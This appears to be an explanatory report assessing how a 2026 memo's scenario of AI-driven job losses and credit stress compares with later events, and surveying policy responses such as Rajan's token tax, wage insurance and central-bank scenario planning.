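Citrini dated the first mass-market shopping agents to early 2027, but they arrived sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked each time, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

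Ten million is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and people who set up an agent don't necessarily let it shop for them. The memo's scenario also depends on agents that look for the cheapest seller and avoid card fees. Dots buy things through the accounts a user connects, and many people will connect accounts that have a credit card attached. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, so its agent may not search as hard for the lowest price as the memo's open-source agent, which doesn't depend on advertising.

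Ordinary use of AI is much further behind. In the memo, the median American uses 400,000 tokens a day by March 2027, ten times as many as at the end of 2026. That implies about 40,000 a day now, or roughly 30,000 English words. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that only 53% of US employees used AI at work even a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. The median employee therefore barely uses it at work. People may use it more at home, but hardly enough to reach 30,000 words a day. About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Use at work has been rising, though only gradually, so Citadel's description of it as "stable" is out of date.

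The agents' capabilities have advanced much faster. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

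In the memo's June 2028, agents handle "many-weeks-long" research and development tasks. Extending METR's trend over the 19 months from November 2026 gives:

27 × 2^(19 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1,050 hours

That is about 26 working weeks, so if the trend holds, real agents would be more capable than Citrini's. This is an extrapolation, and a small change in the doubling time changes the result greatly. If the horizon doubled half as fast, every 7.2 months, it would reach about 170 hours, or four weeks, a little less than the memo describes.

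METR's 27-hour figure is based on a 50% success rate, on tasks with answers that a computer or a person can check. Most of a product manager's job doesn't consist of such tasks. Still, this assumption sounded more like science fiction in February than any other in the memo, and it now looks like one of the safer ones.

Agents have improved at least as fast as Citrini assumed, but layoffs haven't followed. This gap is probably the most useful result of the comparison. It fits Citadel Securities' argument that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, though it doesn't show how long the delay will last.

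### Loans to software companies

The memo's credit crisis does not start until April 2027, when Moody's downgrades $18 billion of debt owed by 14 software companies. The first defaults follow that summer.

Blue Owl's restricted fund and Thoma Bravo's loss of Medallia were early signs of strain, but they don't amount to a wave of defaults. Investors can withdraw from a fund out of fear even when its borrowers are repaying their loans.

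Higher interest rates will make the memo's prediction harder to test. Most private credit loans have floating rates, so borrowers pay more when the Fed raises its rate. An extra percentage point on a $3.75 billion loan, the size of Zendesk's original one, costs $37.5 million a year. If software companies default in 2027, some will do so because they lost customers to AI, some because they can't afford the interest, and many for both reasons.

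Citrini worried about loans to companies that AI would ruin, but by the end of the year investors were also worried about loans to the companies building AI. In November, SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had to offer a yield of 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Lichtenberg quoted, took this as a sign that money was drying up for weaker AI borrowers such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

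### The shares that fell in the autumn

The same reversal happened in the stock market. In the memo, Nvidia keeps posting record revenue while companies that depend on consumers collapse. On 4 December 2026, technology shares fell more than 3.8%, Xinhua reported. Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. Senators had questioned its chief executive the day before about the suspected diversion of its chips. Investors were also worried about OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. But more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, according to Associated Press. The supermarket chain Kroger and the cosmetics retailer Ulta both gained after reporting better profits than analysts had expected.

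ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) attributed the autumn's fall to doubts about AI's profits, the cost of borrowing to build data centres, a political backlash against them, and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has since returned. It did not include job losses among the causes. Investors had returned to their 2025 fear that AI was a bubble.

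The S&P 500 was about 6% higher on 4 December than just before the memo appeared. Of the companies the memo names, ServiceNow has come closest to what the memo described, but its shares fell because of a forecast of slower growth rather than a decline in its business.

A fall in AI stocks could still hurt consumer spending, in a way Citrini didn't describe. In the University of Michigan's November survey, the people with the largest stock holdings reported that their finances had got worse, and the survey's director linked this to the turmoil in AI stocks. These are largely the same high earners whose spending the memo's scenario depends on. They might spend less because AI disappointed investors, even if their own jobs were safe.

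The backlash also differs from the memo's, in which protesters blockade AI companies over lost jobs. ABC News reported that Texas and Georgia had elected governors who promised to stop new data centres. If the governors succeed, computing will be scarcer and more expensive, so AI would replace workers more slowly.

### Which links have held so far

The abilities of AI agents and the agent products on sale have both moved in the direction the memo described. Hiring of young office workers has also moved slightly in that direction, though economists still dispute why. Layoffs, job openings and bond yields have not, and the memo's displacement spiral depends on layoffs.

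It is too early to judge the rest. Mastercard's first-quarter results, which Citrini dated to 29 April 2027, will be the first proper test of whether agents are avoiding card fees. The imagined downgrade of software debt falls in the same month. The jump in unemployment claims, the memo's main turning point, isn't due until the third quarter of 2027.

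## What did Raghuram Rajan ask of policymakers, and has anyone done it?

In *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* (2026), Raghuram Rajan asked governments to work out several ways AI could change the economy and to start preparing before they knew which one would happen. Rajan teaches finance at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 2003 to 2006 and ran India's central bank from 2013 to 2016. He wrote the commentary with help from Akhil Rajan, a Yale law student, for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers. Free Press Journal's *Former RBI governor Raghuram Rajan says AI job apocalypse may be exaggerated* (2026) covered the commentary on 16 March, three weeks after the sell-off.

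Central banks, governments and research groups have produced many AI scenarios, some before Rajan asked, but they have done much less to prepare.

### High prices or low prices

Rajan thought the memo exaggerated how quickly AI would replace workers outside software and a few other industries. Automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but American phone companies didn't replace their last human operator until the 1980s. Established companies also have procedures to assure customers that a service will work, which helps them compete with newcomers that have better technology. Even where AI ruins old companies, lower costs can create work that nobody had thought of, just as the internet created jobs for influencers.

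The last operator's retirement is a poor measure of speed, though, because most operators could have lost their jobs long before. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mentions research on telephone operators who were displaced in the 1930s and struggled to find new work. A technology can spread slowly across a country and still displace the people in one occupation suddenly.

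In other ways, Rajan thought the memo wasn't pessimistic enough. He imagined a future in which only a few AI companies and their investors gain. These companies pull ahead of their competitors and charge high prices, which customers pay because AI lets them lay off office workers. Those workers look for similar jobs, and if they find none, they compete to be gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. Plumbers and masons are safe until former office workers retrain or robots improve.

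If AI companies keep most of the savings from AI, as in this future, prices fall much less. That removes the main reassurance from Krugman and other critics of the memo, who had argued that AI would make goods cheaper, so people's incomes would go further.

In Rajan's other future, the leading AI models are so alike that none of their makers can charge much. Many office workers may still lose their jobs. But the companies that use AI keep more of what it saves them, so they can cut prices, sell more and hire people elsewhere. Lower prices also make workers' savings last longer.

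Rajan thought the low-price future was more likely on current trends, and the later release of Kimi K3, at about half the price of the leading American models, fits his view. He said governments could help bring about low prices by regulating what AI companies charge or by refusing to protect them from rivals that copy their models. Either step would give companies less reason to spend billions training a model, because they couldn't charge much for it or anyone could copy it.

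### Whom to tax and whom to pay

If the high-price future arrived anyway, a government could tax the AI companies, their employees and their shareholders, and compensate the people who lost out. Rajan expected the companies to lobby hard against this, and he also saw practical problems.

Officials would have to work out which profits came from AI. They would also have to distinguish workers displaced by AI from those who lost their jobs because their employer had too few customers or because they performed poorly. Governments have already found it hard to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

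Rajan expected governments to avoid these questions by paying generous benefits to everyone out of work, whatever the cause. But many jobs would still need people, and employers would have to offer more to attract them. Suppose a restaurant can pay a cook at most $38,000, and people will take the job only if it pays $10,000 more than benefits. If benefits are $25,000, the restaurant can hire someone for $35,000. If benefits rise to $30,000, the job disappears because applicants want $40,000, which is more than the restaurant can pay.

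This is a serious problem when employers can't find enough applicants. It matters less in a slump like the one in the memo, where businesses have too few customers and benefits give people money to spend.

Rajan also worried about the AI companies' debts. Lenders expect those companies to earn large profits, but a company that came close to a monopoly would probably face taxes or price controls that reduced its profits. He asked how it would then repay its loans, and whether a financial crisis would follow. Lenders could also lose money in Rajan's low-price future, because competition would hold down profits even without government intervention.

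Rajan concluded that there were "no easy public responses", and that societies would have to experiment by improving the safety net somewhat and encouraging businesses to create jobs and retrain people. His best hope was that AI would spread slowly enough for workers to learn to use it, and that the industry would be competitive enough for the gains to be shared.

Rajan wrote that it was time to "map out the possible scenarios and start preparing for them". He didn't say which institution should do the work, how many scenarios it needed or when it should finish. He also didn't ask governments to assume that mass unemployment was coming.

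### From "science fiction" to a tax on AI

Rajan had sounded calmer on 27 February, four days after the sell-off. In a Bloomberg Television interview reported by Business Today, he warned against getting "overly wound up" about "science fiction" scenarios. He argued that the people who create a technology are the fastest to use it and don't see how much longer everyone else takes. He was mainly discussing India's software and office-services companies. He thought they could adapt if they retrained quickly, partly because an Indian consultant costs about a fifth as much as a Western one and can use the same AI tools.

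The interview and the commentary are compatible. In February, Rajan was judging what would probably happen, and in March he was asking governments to prepare for what might happen.

In August he made a more specific proposal in a column. Business Today's *'AI Jobocalypse': Raghuram Rajan proposes AI token tax to curb job losses* (2026) gives its original title as "How Corporations Can Mitigate an AI Jobocalypse". The column, reprinted in Oman Observer as *How corporations can mitigate AI job losses* (2026), proposes a tax on the tokens, or pieces of text, that companies' AI systems process. Rajan would set the rate low and raise it gradually so that it doesn't stop companies from adopting AI.

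Rajan argued that the tax system favours machines, since a US company pays Social Security contributions for each worker but not for AI. The employer's rate is 6.2%, so someone earning $100,000 costs the company an extra $6,200. If AI could do the same work for $20,000, a 6.2% tax would raise its price to $21,240. That would remove the bias, but the company would still save about $85,000 by replacing the worker. A tax that only removes the bias would therefore mainly protect jobs where AI is slightly cheaper than a person.

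Rajan paired the tax with a credit for companies that train their workers. A company could use a third of the credit for each year, up to three, that the worker stayed employed, even with a different employer. This would give companies a reason to teach skills that other employers want. It could also lead them to train the people who were already least likely to lose their jobs.

The memo's co-author Alap Shah had suggested a tax much sooner. On 24 February, the day after the sell-off, he told Bloomberg TV that governments should consider taxing windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. He described a scenario in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. That would be about 4 million people, since the US has about 158 million employees and, by the memo's count, half are white-collar. It would be more than five times the actual fall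 in white-collar employment since April 2023.

Shah also disclosed that his fund generally had "a set of shorts out" against businesses it expected AI to disrupt, and that it owned many semiconductor shares. He didn't name the businesses, so it is unclear whether the fund gained from the falls in DoorDash or American Express. He said the market reacted more strongly than he and his colleagues had expected.

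### How scenario planning works

The Canadian bank Scotiabank (2026), which ran three AI scenarios through its model of the economy, describes the method as exploring a range of plausible outcomes instead of relying on one forecast. Planners usually begin with the uncertainties that matter most, such as how fast companies adopt AI and how much they pay for it. They write a few futures that differ in those respects and work out what each would mean for jobs, tax revenue and banks. Then they consider each possible policy in every future, looking for policies that do tolerably in all of them, even if they aren't the best in any. They also pick early signs that would show which future was arriving, and decide beforehand how to respond.

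In a survey that ended in February 2026, economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Someone who only wanted to know which future was likely might ignore that possibility, but a planner would look for a modest step to take now that would help a lot if progress was that rapid and do no harm otherwise.

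A stress test is narrower. Regulators choose one "severe but plausible" shock (quoted in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026) and check whether banks and other institutions could withstand it. They don't need a good future for comparison because they are looking for weaknesses.

### Three policies in two futures

Rajan's two futures can show how the method works. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that in both futures, 4 million people lose jobs that paid $80,000 and find worse ones, and that AI companies spend $200 billion a year providing their services. The three policies are:

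- a 50% tax on AI companies' profits
- a 10% tax on what businesses spend on AI
- wage insurance, which pays people who take a worse job half the difference between their old and new pay

| | High-price future | Low-price future |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' sales | $600bn | $220bn |
| AI companies' profits | $400bn | $20bn |
| Displaced workers' new pay | $45,000 | $65,000 |
| Profits tax raises | $200bn | $10bn |
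| Tax on AI spending raises | $60bn | $22bn |
| Wage insurance costs | $70bn | $30bn |

The profits tax raises far more than the wage insurance costs in the high-price future, but only a third of what is needed in the low-price one. The tax on AI spending falls short by $10 billion or less in both, so it works tolerably well in either, although it reduces the benefit of cheap AI in the low-price future. The profits tax also takes money from companies that may need it to repay their debts.

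Wage insurance costs less when there is less harm, without anyone having to predict how much there will be. It also avoids two of Rajan's problems. Officials don't need to know why someone lost a job, and it doesn't raise the wage employers must offer, because only people who go back to work receive it. But it gives nothing to people who can't find work, and some employers might offer lower wages because they know the government will make up part of the difference.

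A planner might therefore start with wage insurance and a small tax on AI spending, and draft a profits tax without putting it into force yet. AI companies' profit margins would be a good early sign of which future is coming, since they are 67% of sales in the high-price future and 9% in the low-price one. The government could announce in advance that the profits tax would begin if margins passed, say, 30%.

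Price and Suresh (2026) did a detailed version of this for the research organisation RAND in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. They also compared AI sold at monopoly prices with AI sold at cost, and considered whether displaced workers found new jobs. In one of their cases, AI displaces 10% of the workforce. They found that federal revenue was highly vulnerable, as one would expect when the government depends mostly on taxing pay.

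### Who has mapped the futures?

The exercise closest to Rajan's request took place ten weeks before the memo. On 10 and 11 December 2025, the IMF and a University of Virginia research group held a workshop on AI and the world economy. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) published the results in April as *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups to discuss two scenarios.

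In both scenarios, AI matches human experts within five years. The heads of the leading AI companies gave this timetable, which was much faster than economists' median forecast. The organisers chose it to prepare people for events outside their normal range. The scenarios differ in how quickly everyone else adopts the technology.

In the slower scenario, called "baseline diffusion", strict regulation, job protection and public hostility hold AI back. In 2027 investors start to doubt the AI companies' projections, and businesses that borrowed to build data centres get into trouble. In "runaway diffusion", AI spreads under few rules, a few large companies dominate it, and robots build more robots.

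The groups first assumed that governments changed nothing. In both scenarios, they expected productivity to grow and most of the gains to go to owners of capital. In the slower scenario, licences, unions and political protection keep older workers in their jobs, while younger workers struggle. Stanford researchers had already reported a similar gap between younger and older workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, though economists dispute whether AI caused it. In the runaway scenario, people who lose their jobs default on consumer loans, which weakens the banks, much as in the memo. The groups were less sure than Citrini about prices, because AI would increase supply and investment while households spent less.

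They then discussed what governments might do, and agreed on several things that would be useful in both futures:

- Tax systems should depend less on pay and more on capital income and unusually high profits.
- Benefits should depend less on having had a job.
- Financial regulators should collect data on who has lent to AI companies and who would lose if AI hurt other businesses.
- Governments should track AI adoption in close to real time, and update their scenarios regularly.

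The IMF note warns against blunt "robot taxes". Rajan's token tax comes close to being one because, like the memo's tax on computing, it would fall even on AI that replaces no workers. But his low starting rate would limit the damage.

The exercise had no scenario in which AI progress stalls, so a policy that works in both of its scenarios might still waste money if that happened. The runaway scenario combines fast adoption with a few dominant companies, which makes it hard to tell which of the two causes the harm. Combining the IMF's two speeds with Rajan's two price levels would give four scenarios and separate the effects. The list of participants includes the US Federal Reserve but no finance ministry, although finance ministries would have to design most of the taxes and benefits.

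Tawil instead sorted experts by what they believed. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work within about a decade. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades, because AI makes mistakes and companies are slow to reorganise. The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys. According to Tawil, the three groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and spread, and how many new jobs will follow.

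The evidence in early 2026 could support either of the first two views. On GDPval, a set of work tasks that took professionals an average of seven hours, expert judges rated the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at least as good as the professionals' work 83% of the time. But on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects lasting several days, the best AI system did acceptable work on 4.17% of the projects.

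Tawil recommended watching how capable and reliable AI is, how much the earliest adopters use it, and whether pay and hiring in exposed jobs suggest that it is helping workers or replacing them. Scores have risen quickly on one of Tawil's suggested measures, the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This weakens the patient camp's argument about what AI can do, but not its argument that companies change slowly.

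Tawil argued that all three camps could accept better data and trials of wage insurance and training. Tawil also urged researchers to choose thresholds that would trigger stronger action, but didn't propose any.

Economists have since published more estimates. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how four scenarios would affect the US federal budget over three decades. In the most disruptive scenario, growth is fastest, many people lose work permanently, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital, according to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. They too concluded that policies suited to several scenarios would be especially valuable. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's research institute,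 modelled modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment.

### What could the worst case cost?

*Modeling ghost GDP*, a discussion paper from the Predistribution Initiative, uses Citrini's phrase in its title. The Initiative is a nonprofit that works with investors to reduce inequality. Its director, Delilah Rothenberg, wrote in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* that the group had begun the modelling, with help from Claude, before Citrini's memo appeared.

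The paper has four scenarios, with unemployment at 4.4%, 10%, 15% and 20%. In the mildest, nobody loses work overall, but about 16 million people move into insecure jobs and together earn $160 billion less, or about $10,000 each. The researchers traced the lost income through loans, bonds, shares, pensions and insurance:

| | Mildest scenario | Harshest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.4% | 20% |
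| Fall in GDP | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| Household loan defaults | $133–153bn | $731–963bn |
| Corporate loan defaults | $283bn | $920bn–1.1tn |
| Losses on corporate bonds | $795bn | $2.5–3.8tn |
| Fall in share prices | 20–25% | 83–96% |
| Loss to shareholders | $13.6–17.2tn | $57.4–66.0tn |
| Total at risk | About $15–18tn | $62–72tn |

Shares make up more than 90% of the total in both columns, so the totals depend almost entirely on how far share prices would fall. The harshest estimate is comparable to the crash of 1929–32, when the Dow lost 89%. In the memo, by contrast, the S&P 500 falls 38% when unemployment reaches 10.2%.

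The researchers deliberately left out any productivity gains from AI. Rothenberg stressed that the figures "are not forecasts" and show what would be at risk if nothing made up for the lost wages. Leaving out those gains is reasonable for studying household loans, which people repay mostly from their wages. It works much less well for shares, because a company that replaces workers with AI may earn more, at least until its customers run short of money. The estimates for defaults are therefore more useful than the totals.

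The paper also tests a 3% tax on AI companies' revenue. If they had sales of $3 trillion, the tax would raise $90 billion, enough to replace at most 35% of the lost spending in the mildest scenario and 3% in the harshest. With 10% of workers displaced, AI revenue would have to reach about $36 trillion, more than US GDP, for the tax to replace all the lost spending. A 3% rate is therefore far too low for a crisis, though a higher one might help. The Initiative prefers giving workers shares and a say in how companies are run, which it was founded to promote.

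### Central banks and governments

Some central bankers were already thinking in scenarios. On 17 February, five days before the memo, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described three possible futures for AI and jobs. They ranged from a complete stall in adoption to widespread job-market damage, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026). In the worst, a "jobless boom" would leave many people "essentially unemployable", according to Lichtenberg's *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible* (2026). Barr's speech drew attention to the risk but didn't test any policies.

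The Bank of England went further, but later turned to other dangers. On 5 March, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank planned to war-game an AI shock because of fears of vast job losses. It would also consider adding the results to its stress tests, to allow for a surge in defaults by households and companies. That scenario was very close to the second half of the memo.

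In April the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee, which had called for AI stress tests, that it was working on scenarios for the economy and financial markets, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. But Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the testing would focus on "herding", in which AI systems used by traders all sell at once.

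Claims Journal reported that by October the Bank was considering AI as one option for its next test of the whole financial system but had not decided. The test then under way, on private credit and other private markets, included some AI disruption. It assumed that AI companies' shares fell and AI development slowed, which is the opposite of what happens in the memo.

In November, the Bank confirmed that it would include advanced AI in a 2027 test of banks' defences against cyberattacks and their ability to keep services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that month, also focused on cyber risks and on the increasingly opaque ways AI companies borrow. This was a sensible response, since AI had become much better at hacking and mass layoffs had not begun, but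 it left the Bank without an announced test of the danger it had set out to study in March.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is the clearest case of a government doing the first half of what Rajan asked. It describes five futures. In the mildest, "slow burn", legal and social limits hold AI back and few kinds of workers lose their jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. In the most extreme, "take-off", the economy grows substantially while many people lose work and developers neglect safety.

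Among finance ministries, Australia's Treasury has studied the question in some detail. Switzer's *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* reports that the Treasury expects AI to raise productivity and to have "profound" effects on the labour market. Kyabram Free Press' *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* reported that the work would underpin much of the AI chapter in the government's October report on the country's long-term future. From these accounts, the work looks more like a forecast with a wide margin of error than a set of scenarios for testing policies.

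In the US, the debate is now about who should own the AI companies. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest ones give the public half the equity in their AI businesses, in newly issued shares. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, wrote that the bill drew on their proposal. President Trump has explored voluntary government stakes instead, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*. Unlike a profits tax, handing over shares takes no cash from a company with debts to repay. But the shares would be worth a great deal in Rajan's high-price future and much less in his low-price one, so they would not be a reliable way to pay for benefits.

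### Can a vivid scenario mislead planners?

Critics worry that governments will prepare for whichever future makes the best story. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, written for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) argued that the tax code doesn't need an "apocalypse clause". Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* pointed out that mass unemployment would require AI both to raise productivity enormously and to replace workers more than it helped them. Central banks would also probably respond by cutting interest rates, and governments by spending more.

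Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with professional forecasters showed that experts have this problem too. An official who has spent two days discussing robots that build robots may end up thinking they are more likely, even if the organisers never said they were. The choice of scenarios can have the same effect. Everyone at the IMF exercise had to assume very rapid AI progress, which economists in the later survey gave only a 14% chance.

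The best protection is to use several scenarios that point in different directions, including at least one in which AI disappoints. The UK's five scenarios do this better than the IMF's two. Planners can also ask how likely a future would have to be to justify each policy. Suppose better data and a trial of wage insurance cost $2 billion and would save $50 billion if large job losses came. They are worth paying for if the chance of such losses is above 4%. A heavy tax on AI that cost the economy $30 billion whatever happened, and saved the same $50 billion if the losses came, would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 60%.

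A vivid story may push an official's estimate from 5% to 15%, but that wouldn't change either decision. The harder choices are about policies with costs between those two, where governments need to know when to act. Neither the IMF note nor Tawil's paper gives a level of unemployment, a fall in pay or a rate of AI adoption at which a government should expand beyond trials.
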